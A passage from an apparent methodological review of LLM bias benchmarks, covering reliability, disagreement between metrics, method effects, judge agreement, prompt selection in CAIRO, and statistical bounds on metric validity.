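The metrics would fail to agree on this panel if they were noisy, but also if the models were nearly identical. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, to widen the range. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. BBQ also became less saturated, and differences between models accounted for about 11% of the variance in its scores.

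Agreement did not recover, with a W of 0.13 across all sixteen models and six metrics, which is not significant, and 0.11 (p = 0.68) among the six weaker models alone. Only two of the six metrics showed more bias in the weaker group than in the leading one. Guey and colleagues infer that similarity between models had made the scores less reliable, but that agreement was low for another reason, most likely because the metrics measure different constructs.

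The rise in reliability does support range restriction as an explanation for the noise. The second inference is weaker, because reliability was still too low for much agreement to show:

| Pair | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Marked Personas and BiasLab | 0.40 |
| Marked Personas and OpinionQA | 0.30 |
| BiasLab and OpinionQA | 0.17 |

Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliabilities on the larger panel, and nine of the fifteen pairs include at least one of them. If BOLD also adds nothing, six metrics of a single construct would have an expected Kendall's W of about 0.21, but significance with sixteen models requires roughly 0.28. The control would therefore probably have failed to find agreement whether the metrics were noisy measures of one construct or measured different constructs. It also omitted the two most reliable metrics, WinoBias and Hiring, because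 Guey and colleagues did not run them on the weaker models.

Longer tests would give a clearer answer. The general Spearman-Brown formula says how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from R to a target T:

k = T(1 − R) / [R(1 − T)].

Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a target of 0.8 on the original panel, Hiring needs about 38 items, Marked Personas 248 and BiasLab around 1,000. At those lengths, two metrics that measure the same construct should correlate at about 0.8, and it would be hard to attribute a correlation near zero to noise.

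### Opposite directions

Guey and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the average scores. Scores lean towards women on BiasLab and Hiring, which require a definite answer from the model. They lean towards men or the stereotype on Marked Personas and WinoBias, which record what a model writes or assumes by default, and also on OpinionQA. They argue that noise alone would not make the direction vary with test format in this way.

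The opposite directions are stronger evidence than the rankings. Each direction is an average over all the models, so it doesn't require a test to distinguish one model from another, and random error would rarely give stable averages on opposite sides of zero. Both results can also be true if the tests measure different constructs, since a model could assume that a mechanic is a man and still prefer the woman when two equally good mechanics apply for a job.

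But metrics that point in opposite directions can still rank models alike, as A and B did, and the signed scores on WinoBias and Hiring suggest that this is partly true here. The results also don't quite fit the grouping by format. OpinionQA makes the model choose a point on a scale, but its result matches those of the free-writing tests, and Discrim-Eval requires decisions but shows no lean.

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for socioeconomic status and age, using the eight metrics that don't depend on gendered words and 124 items per topic. The results for socioeconomic status resemble those for gender (W = 0.10, p = 0.82), but the metrics disagreed even more sharply about the direction of bias. In the hiring test, models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. BiasLab's average was also against the elite, at −0.90, while Marked Personas leaned mildly towards the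 stereotype, at +0.30.

The results for age differed in two ways. The split by format did not hold, because scores on the hiring test showed a preference for younger candidates, in line with the stereotype, while BiasLab scores tended in the opposite direction. The rankings also agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). Guey and colleagues discount this agreement. It rests on only seven models, partly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between candidates by age, and it is no longer significant when they remove the two metrics with the least variation (W = 0.26, p = 0.14).

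Their caution is reasonable, but removing metrics also makes a test less sensitive, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the agreement was false. BBQ was far from saturated on age, where it had the second-widest spread of scores of any metric. The noise explanation predicts some agreement on a topic where a previously flat metric separates the models, though a single result on seven models is weak evidence.

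Guey and colleagues consider different constructs the better-supported explanation, but not a proven one. They call their rebuilding of the tests the most important caveat, since nobody has checked the new versions against the originals. All the clear evidence of a lean towards women comes from their own BiasLab metric and the hiring test they devised for this study. The study is also entirely in English and leaves out race, because leading models answer direct questions about race so neutrally that there is nothing to rank.

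### One question in two formats

Keeping the content fixed is a cleaner way to test the effect of format. Marcuzzi and colleagues did this with ten open models. In one format they asked about each person separately, and in the other they made the model choose between two people. They sampled 25 answers per prompt and swapped the order of the options so that any tendency to pick option A would cancel out. Scores run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no preference.

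One set of scenarios, adapted from Discrim-Eval, offers people something desirable. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman nearly nine times in ten, for a score of 0.77. When it considered them separately, its score was about zero. Guey and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with no preference on Discrim-Eval, which asks about one person at a time, and a clear preference for women on the hiring test. In the Llama comparison, both formats used the same scenarios, so a difference in content can't explain the gap.

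The two formats probably measure different things. A model that accepts every applicant gets a bias score of zero in the separate format, regardless of how it would choose between applicants for a single job. That matters little for a tool that checks whether applicants meet a minimum standard, but a lot for one that selects one applicant.

The 0.77 comes from prompts that told the model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the same model scored 0.24. When Marcuzzi and colleagues tried 54 prompt wordings on some of the models and benchmarks, reasoning made scores more consistent across wordings. A tester could therefore make a metric seem more reliable by changing the prompt, but this could also change the size of the measured bias.

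Their BBQ results show how much a saturated metric can hide. Without a neutral option, all ten models leaned towards the stereotype on the ambiguous questions, with scores from 0.06 to 0.34. When the models could choose a neutral answer, they did so at least 80% of the time, and nine of the ten scores fell, by 0.06 to 0.29. Marcuzzi and colleagues call the neutral option's effect marginal, which describes their StereoSet results better than these. Part of the fall may come from the scoring rule, which counts a question as perfectly balanced if every answer to it is neutral.

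### Wording, task and error

Wording and task can each change a score, and *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-stereotype pairs, at least one wording produced a different answer.

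In a matched comparison, answers varied in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical prompts, so repetition alone produced more than half as much instability as rewording did. The wordings also had little effect on how the models ranked. Kendall's tau with the combined ranking was at least 0.93 for four of the five wordings and 0.71 for the fifth.

Changing the task had a larger effect. Gan and colleagues presented the same stereotypes in the formats of BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a fourth benchmark, CLEAR-Bias. Of the 28 pairs of models, nine changed order at least once. Some of these were near ties, but for five pairs the 95% intervals for the difference between the two models fell on opposite sides of zero in different formats. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gave 13 percentage points fewer stereotyped answers than Qwen Plus in the CLEAR-Bias format and 17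 points more in the CrowS-Pairs format.

Noise in the items can't easily explain a reversal of that size. The reversal is better evidence than the low W in Guey and colleagues' study that format changes what a test measures. Reviewers found critical faults in 17 of the 200 converted items they checked, but all nine reversals remained after Gan and colleagues removed the faulty ones.

Split-half reliability can miss variation caused by the prompt template, because both halves of a test usually share one, so its effect is the same in both and doesn't count as error. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model. Their reference was each model's average over 18 conditions, which varied the task, the tone, the source of the opinion and the model's assigned role. An audit with one template differed from this average by 10.6 percentage points, while one that spread its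 responses randomly over the conditions differed by 1.9. The single-template audit also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order relative to the reference, compared with 4.8% for the randomized audit.

Whether this variation counts as error depends on how the score will be used. For a company that will use one fixed prompt, the differences between conditions are differences between constructs, and it has no reason to average over all 18. A regulator who wants to describe a model's behaviour in general would treat the same differences as noise and need to sample many conditions.

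### Measuring a noise floor

Researchers can also compare a difference in scores with how far scores move when nothing important has changed. Kumar (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation* to test whether ten open models are less biased in other languages than in English. Average stereotype scores were lower than in English for every model in all seven other languages. To see how large a gap appears without changing the language, Kumar reworded the 362 English items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The typical gap was 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. The average drop from English was 0.030 in Hindi, well above the noise floor, but 0.007 in Spanish, just below it.

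Kumar also checked whether the statistical test could detect a real change by adding shifts of known size to the reworded scores. The test detected 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02, so a null result is weak evidence against a shift as small as 0.02. A similar check with artificial agreement would have shown how much agreement Guey and colleagues' ranking test could miss.

A lower average could mean that the models had weaker preferences in Hindi or different ones. Across items, English scores correlated at 0.48 with scores for the reworded English items, but at only 0.23 with scores for the translated ones. Noisier measurement in the other languages might have caused this drop, so Kumar had another model reword some of the Hindi and Spanish items without changing their language. Scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish.

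If we treat these figures as rough reliabilities, with 0.48 for English, the expected correlation between languages is at most about 0.63, far above 0.23. This limit may be too high, because the Hindi and Spanish rewordings were gentle and kept the key words, which translation has to change. Even so, noise seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Preferences were about as strong in most of the languages as in English, so the lower averages don't show that the models are fairer in those languages. Kumar's data can't show whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether translation changed what the items express.

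Simple coding mistakes can also make metrics disagree. In one common release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotypical sentence, so a tester who assumes the opposite scores every item backwards. When Kumar put this mistake and a similar one for BBQ back into the analysis, the models appeared to lean slightly against stereotypes in English, and none of the drops in other languages was statistically reliable. A tester can catch the StereoSet mistake by reading a few items next to their labels.

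## When metrics agree for the wrong reason

Two bias metrics can agree closely even when neither measures bias, just as noise and coding mistakes can hide real agreement. Scores on both may depend on a shared format feature, such as the option to answer "not enough info", or on another trait, such as general capability. A researcher may also have chosen the items because they made the metrics agree.

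### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend both on the trait it targets and on the procedure it uses. Comparing two tests of one trait can't separate the two influences. If two multiple-choice tests of gender bias correlate at 0.80, the cause could be gender bias, the multiple-choice format or both. To tell these apart, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods.

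Suppose a researcher tests many models for gender bias and racial bias, measuring each bias with multiple-choice questions and with stories that a language model grades. The table gives invented correlations, with each test's reliability in brackets.

| | Gender, multiple choice | Race, multiple choice | Gender, stories | Race, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
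| Race, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Gender, stories | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Race, stories | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

- Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here the figure is 0.35.
- That figure should be higher than the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method, which is 0.10.
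- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Here it is lower, because that correlation is 0.55.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

Scores on these tests partly reflect the trait being measured, but they reflect the test's format more. A model's score on the multiple-choice gender test predicts its score on the multiple-choice race test better than it predicts its score on the other gender test. A researcher who compared two multiple-choice gender tests might have found a correlation near 0.80 and mistaken it for evidence of convergent validity.

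The correlation of 0.10 might mean that gender bias and racial bias are related, or that something else, such as general capability, raises every correlation in the table. Campbell and Fiske therefore judge a figure like 0.35 by how far it exceeds 0.10 rather than zero.

Their real examples were often worse. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test of the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The children had probably formed one general impression of each classmate. Noise also lowered the second correlation, because the word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of just .28. Correcting both figures with the attenuation formula gives about .91 and .27, so sharing a method still raises the correlation more than sharing a trait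 does.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends correcting for measurement error before making any of these comparisons. It also stresses that the line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a habit of choosing neutral answers is a method effect when measuring stereotypes, but the trait of interest when studying excessive caution.

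### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Existing benchmarks rarely fit this design, because nobody built them to cover every trait with every method. Desai and colleagues adapted it to 56 benchmarks (17 of capability and 39 of safety), which they ran on 53 models from 31 families. The benchmark papers are often vague about what the benchmarks measure, so the researchers grouped those with similar aims under eleven concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias.

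They dropped the four saturated benchmarks and four more that ranked three models differently from HELM, an older benchmark study. Formatting caused these mismatches. On the bAbI benchmark, the prompt asked for a single word although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Two benchmarks with faults like this could agree simply because both rank models by how they handle formatting instructions.

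For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, then averaged the correlations within and between concepts. They repeated the analysis separately for older and newer models.

| Comparison | All models | Before October 2024 | October 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus average within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
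| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus average between them | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Bias scores: same benchmark with different targets, minus different benchmarks with the same target | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| BBQ accuracy: average correlation with reasoning, minus average with bias (signs ignored) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

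Benchmarks of the same capability agreed much better than benchmarks of the same safety concept. Correlations among the bias benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Leaving aside summarization, though, benchmarks of different capabilities correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same one, so a high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

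Rankings use only a model's total score on each benchmark. For the 37 benchmarks whose answers are simply right or wrong, Desai and colleagues also tested whether a pair seemed to draw on one ability or two. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model m answers item i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. They fitted one version in which a model has the same ability on both benchmarks and another in which it has a separate ability on each. They then used both versions to predict the fifth of the answers that they had held back. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

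If separate abilities barely improve the predictions, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two. The average improvement was 0.012 for benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept. It was largest between refusal and over-refusal, at 0.062. It was 0.011 between reasoning and knowledge, smaller than the 0.016 among reasoning benchmarks. These findings support the ranking results, but we can conclude little about bias from them because only three bias benchmarks had suitable items.

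The comparison of gender and race scores is more informative about bias and comes close to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. If benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with other benchmarks' gender scores than with BBQ's own race score. Desai and colleagues found instead that gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by 0.72 on average, than scores for the same target from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average between different benchmarks was at most 0.28. A general tendency to be biased against every group can't easily explain the gap, because it would have raised the correlations between benchmarks as well.

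Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree more when they share a score format. They took benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. When they distinguished three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language-model judge and everything else, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

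This result is weaker evidence of a method effect than the one for gender and race. In that sample, judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so format and concept nearly coincide. The estimate relies heavily on the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark and on the strong correlations between reasoning and comprehension, which general capability could also explain. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since the coefficients barely changed when Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge.

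They accept that benchmarks with low correlations may be well made, because a safety concept can have several valid parts. They compare this with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. Two bias benchmarks could likewise each measure a different harm well. Even the gap of 0.72 could have an innocent explanation. One benchmark might measure unfair decisions and the other stereotyped answers, each a real form of bias that affects gender and race alike. In that case, "gender bias" would be a misleading name for either score.

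### General capability as a shared trait

BBQ accuracy counts correct answers to both the ambiguous questions and the other half of the dataset, where the description gives the answer. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They point out that a model might wrongly answer "John" to an ambiguous question because of a stereotype or just because of poor reasoning. In the same test, however, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability.

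The two halves of BBQ correlate very differently with general capability. Across chat models, *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 for the questions with a stated answer and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones, compared with 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs. BBQ's designers included the questions with stated answers as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but developers have reported accuracy on them as a safety result. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer that relies on this score could appear to reduce bias just by releasing a model with better reading comprehension.

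Capability can also make a model look more biased. One test in the DecodingTrust collection has a model predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender. Its score is based on the gap in predictions between groups. This score correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than it correlated with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real income inequality may produce larger gaps.

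A high correlation between a bias benchmark and a capability benchmark doesn't always mean that both measure the same ability. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, which tests whether models can tell if two database records describe the same thing. But assuming separate abilities for the two benchmarks improved item-level predictions by 0.063, as much as it did for refusal and over-refusal. Models' total scores on CALM and EntityMatching moved together even though their patterns of right and wrong answers did not.

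Model size is a likely reason for such correlations. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind them was apparently a proxy for size. The open models in Desai and colleagues' panel ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, any two scores that improve with size will correlate, whatever else they measure.

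Researchers can estimate how much agreement remains among equally capable models. If x and y are two bias metrics and z is a capability score, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.50 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so capability could account for nearly all of their agreement. This adjustment can also remove some genuine agreement, because more capable models may really be less biased if their developers put the most work into reducing bias. Desai and colleagues did not remove the main shared factor from their data, but they recommend that future studies do so.

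A strong correlation with capability can be an accident of which models were tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety score and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on twenty. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.97 for the first result, which excludes 0.16. But the formula assumes that the models are a random sample, which is rarely true of the first few that a researcher can conveniently run.

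A capability benchmark such as MMLU can still serve as a negative control, a comparison in which no strong relationship should appear. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) formalizes this idea as a test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a forbidden one, such as an applicant's race. The algorithm fails unless the data clearly show that it does. Under the same rule, a bias metric would have to correlate clearly more strongly with other bias metrics than with MMLU.

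### Agreement among language-model judges

Metrics that score free text often rely on the same judge or classifier, which is another shared method. An obvious remedy is to check whether several judges agree, and they usually do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales to make 120 judge designs. Each design rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. They measured agreement among the designs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity.

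For sentences like these, then, the choice of judge hardly affects the overall pattern of ratings. The sentences were written to vary widely in tone, which makes agreement easier, just as a mixed group of patients raised the correlation between Bland and Altman's two meters. The average ratings still differed between some pairs of designs, by up to 0.43 points for sentiment and 1.08 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Comparing two studies that used different judges could therefore be misleading despite an alpha of 0.96.

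Agreement among judges doesn't establish that they are right. To check this, Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected ratings from ten people for each sentiment sentence and fifteen for each toxicity sentence. The designs' average ratings differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points on average. On toxicity, the judges' agreement with people was 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the prompt, slightly below their agreement with one another.

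Even good agreement with people may not be enough for a bias test, because the test depends on the difference between groups. If a judge rates every text 0.2 points too high, the error cancels out, but if it does so only for texts that mention Muslims, the error becomes part of the bias score. Judges that all share this error will still agree almost perfectly with each other.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had 60 judge designs mark 600 answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. But when at least 90% of the designs agreed about an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. The accuracy figure is therefore partly another measure of agreement. Any mistake that nearly all the judges made would have counted as correct, though such mistakes were probably rare because the judges were given the verified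 solution.

Other studies measure shared mistakes directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The main set had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

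n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges, or about 3.5 here. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, these three judges from three companies are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose that 3% of the labels were wrong and that three judges each made unrelated mistakes on 5% of the items. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.33. Faulty labels could therefore explain part of the 0.56, though only an unusually bad dataset would explain all of it. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models gave more independent errors, because the two kinds rarely failed on the same items.

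Unanimity can also be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. To check whether the models shared errors because some items were hard, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by disagreement among people, explained little of the original correlation.

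When judges agree more with one another than with a trusted set of labels, they may be agreeing for the wrong reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The study lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them.

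### Searching for prompts that agree

Researchers can also make metrics agree by choosing test items that produce agreement. The best-known case in bias measurement is *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024), which compared BOLD, HONEST and HolisticBias on ten models that are now old, from GPT-2 to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. HolisticBias prompts models with sentences such as "I love being Jewish." For each metric, a classifier rated the toxicity of the models' continuations, and the bias score was the sum of how far each group's toxicity was from the average over all groups.

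The correlation between HolisticBias and HONEST was 0.3 for gender, and the correlation between HolisticBias and BOLD was 0.18 for religion. With ten models, neither figure rules out moderate agreement. Zayed and colleagues nevertheless treated the low correlations as a problem to solve and proposed six causes:

- the grammar of the prompts;
- their wording;
- their source, which affects how closely they resemble a model's training data;
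- the way each metric quantifies bias, such as by toxicity or by a list of hurtful words;
- the content of the prompts, since some are more likely to provoke a hostile answer;
- the groups compared, since BOLD covers only actors and actresses for gender, while HolisticBias includes transgender and non-binary people.

Averaging over several versions of a prompt should reduce the effects of grammar and wording, which are close to random error, but not the effects of differences in the groups or in the definition of bias.

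The proposed solution, CAIRO, started by averaging each metric's scores over several versions of its prompts. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each wrote five paraphrases of the prompts, giving 15 extra versions for each metric. CAIRO then tried every combination of a given size that included the original prompts, and kept the combinations for which the two metrics correlated most strongly. The correlations rose to 0.90 for gender (p = 0.0009) and 0.98 for religion (p = 0.00006).

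Those p-values can't be read in the usual way, because an ordinary p-value applies to one comparison that the researcher chose beforehand, whereas CAIRO reports the best of a huge number. There are 3,003 ways to choose five paraphrases from 15, and so about nine million ways to choose five for each of two metrics. Many of these combinations overlap, so they amount to far fewer than nine million independent attempts. But even with only 770 independent attempts, two unrelated metrics would reach a p-value of 0.0009 about half the time.

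One of Zayed and colleagues' own results suggests that selection caused much of the increase in correlation. If random differences in wording had been the main reason for the low correlations, adding more paraphrases should have raised the correlation for a typical combination, much as adding items makes a test more reliable, but only the best combinations improved as they grew larger. Selection also changed which models looked most biased. Only two of the five models that had looked most biased on religion were still in the top five afterwards.

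CAIRO's search evidently can't make every pair of metrics agree. It failed to produce high correlations between HolisticBias and BOLD for gender or race, which Zayed and colleagues attribute to the lack of overlap between the groups. But this failure doesn't show how often the search would succeed by chance with another pair, because that depends on how much the scores vary between paraphrases.

Rerunning the search on shuffled scores would show how often it reaches at least 0.90 when the scores are unrelated. This is an ordinary permutation test, except that the researcher keeps all of a model's paraphrase scores together and repeats the whole search after every shuffle. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the search reaches at least 0.90. If that share were high, the original result would be no evidence of a relationship.

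The other check is to choose the paraphrases using one set of models and calculate the correlation on another. Splitting the existing panel in half would leave only five models for the second step, too few for a useful estimate, so the second set should consist of new models. These should also come from other developers, since EleutherAI made six of the original ten. A correlation of 0.90 on twenty new models would be strong evidence that the selected prompts capture something the two metrics share.

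Zayed and colleagues give good reasons for wanting metrics to correlate. Papers on reducing bias use different metrics, so their results are hard to compare, and a method that improves one score may worsen another. Correlated metrics would make results more consistent and could be combined into a single assessment. But that consistency is reliable only if it also holds for models that weren't used to choose the prompts.

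They also concede that correlated metrics may share "the wrong proxy". This could well be true in their study, because they scored all the metrics with the same kind of toxicity classifier. If the classifier treats the names of some religions as signs of toxicity, a model that often repeats those names will look biased on both HolisticBias and BOLD. That correlation could pass the shuffling test and appear again in new models without reflecting any hostility in the models' text.

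## What correlations can and cannot say about which metric is right

Even if two bias metrics measure the same construct by different methods, their correlation does not show which is more accurate. A metric's accuracy is its **validity coefficient**, the correlation between its scores and the true values of the construct. Researchers cannot observe this coefficient without a reference standard. But the validity coefficients of two metrics limit the range of possible correlations between them, so researchers can use an observed correlation to infer which validity coefficients are possible.

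### One correlation and two unknowns

Convert everything to standard scores. Let t be a model's true bias, and let a and b be the validity coefficients of metrics A and B. If each metric rises with t in a straight line,

score on A = a × t + error

score on B = b × t + error.

The correlation between standard scores is the average of their product. If the errors are unrelated to t and to each other, every term that contains an error averages out to zero. The average of t² is 1, which leaves

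r = a × b.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* confirms the rule by simulation. When two methods correlated with the truth at 0.9 and 0.8, their correlations with each other centred on 0.72.

A correlation of 0.3 therefore fits a perfect metric A and a poor metric B (validities of 1.0 and 0.3), the reverse (0.3 and 1.0), or two middling metrics (0.55 and 0.55). If BBQ's validity were 0.3, even a perfect new metric would correlate with it at 0.3, so a developer who found that correlation could not conclude from it alone that the new metric was bad. Validities of −1.0 and −0.3 would also produce a correlation of 0.3, though both metrics would then be negatively correlated with actual bias.

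Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, makes the same point about a correlation of 0.4 between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. Schimmack cites Cronbach and Meehl, the psychologists who introduced the term "construct validity" in 1955. They warned that if a correlation differs from what a theory predicts, the fault could lie in either test or in the theory's account of the construct.

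Reliability can sometimes help show which metric is better. Random error is unrelated to the true value, so a metric's validity can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If A has a reliability of 0.25, its validity is at most 0.5. If A and B correlate at 0.3, B's validity must then be at least 0.6, so B is the better metric. The same reasoning works whenever one metric's reliability is lower than its correlation with the other, but high reliability doesn't show which metric is better. The inference also requires accurate estimates of the reliability and the correlation, and the two metrics' errors must be independent.

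### What a low correlation rules out

Other limits hold even when the errors are related. Add together each model's standard scores on A and B. The sum has a variance of 2 + 2r, and its covariance with t is a + b, so its correlation with the truth is

(a + b) / √(2 + 2r).

No correlation can exceed 1, so a + b is at most √(2 + 2r). The smaller of the two validities can be no more than half of that:

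smaller validity ≤ √[(1 + r)/2].

| Correlation between two metrics | Highest validity that both could have |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

If two metrics of the same construct are uncorrelated, at least one of them has a validity of 0.71 or less. This limit does not show which one. It is also fairly generous, because it allows for errors that happen to cancel what the metrics share.

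It becomes much tighter with more metrics. Suppose k metrics are all uncorrelated with one another, and a researcher predicts the true values from all of them in one regression. The share of variance that the regression explains is the sum of the squared validities, which can't exceed 100%:

v₁² + v₂² + … + vₖ² ≤ 1.

Eight such metrics can't all have validities above √(1/8), or about 0.35. One could have a validity of 1, but only if the other seven had validities of 0.

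Similar reasoning applies to Kendall's W. The average rank correlation between a set of metrics and any single ranking of the models, including the true one, is at most √W. The eight gender-bias metrics that ranked nine models had a W of 0.07, which gives a limit of 0.26. So whatever the true order of those models is, the eight rankings matched it poorly on average. The limit applies to the scores as measured, including their noise, so longer versions of the same tests might do better. It also assumes a single true order. If the metrics measure different constructs, each could be accurate about its own construct.

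The rate at which two pass-or-fail tests disagree sets a minimum for their combined error rate. In Subramonian and colleagues' comparison of two pronoun tests, models passed one test and failed the other on 20.2% of instances. If each instance has one correct verdict, exactly one test is wrong on each of these, so the two error rates add up to at least 20.2%, and at least one test is wrong on 10.1% of instances or more. Either test's error rate could still be as high as 100%, because both tests could be wrong on every instance where they agree. The assumption of one correct verdict may fail here, because a model's most likely pronoun can differ from the one it writes, in which case both verdicts are true.

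High correlations guarantee surprisingly little. Two metrics can correlate perfectly and both have a validity of zero, if the same irrelevant influence drives them. Even comparison with an established metric may not help. If A has a known validity of a, B correlates with it at r, and their errors may be related, then

b ≥ a × r − √[(1 − a²)(1 − r²)].

When a and r are both 0.9, B's validity is at least 0.62. When both are 0.7, the formula gives −0.02, so B might have no validity. The correlation guarantees that B has some validity only if a² + r² is greater than 1. Comparing a new measure with one whose validity is already established, as Jacobs and Wallach require, therefore gives a guarantee only when the established measure is very good or the correlation is very high.

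### Adding a third metric

With three metrics, there are three correlations and three unknown validities. If all the errors are independent, the product rule gives r_AB = ab, r_AC = ac and r_BC = bc. Multiplying two of the correlations and dividing by the other isolates one validity:

a² = (r_AB × r_AC) / r_BC.

Epidemiologists call this the method of triads. *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study– 3* applies it to sleep duration measured by a survey, a diary and a device called the Daysimeter. The method assumes that each measurement rises linearly with true sleep duration and that the errors of the three are independent.

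Suppose A and B correlate at 0.3, A and C at 0.6, and B and C at 0.2. The formula gives A a validity of √(0.3 × 0.6/0.2), or 0.95, C a validity of 0.63, and B a validity of 0.32. These values make A look excellent and B poor.

Now suppose that A and C are both multiple-choice tests, and that 0.4 of their correlation comes from the shared format. Only 0.2 is then left for the construct, and the answer changes:

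| Part of the A–C correlation due to shared method | Validity of A | Validity of B | Validity of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
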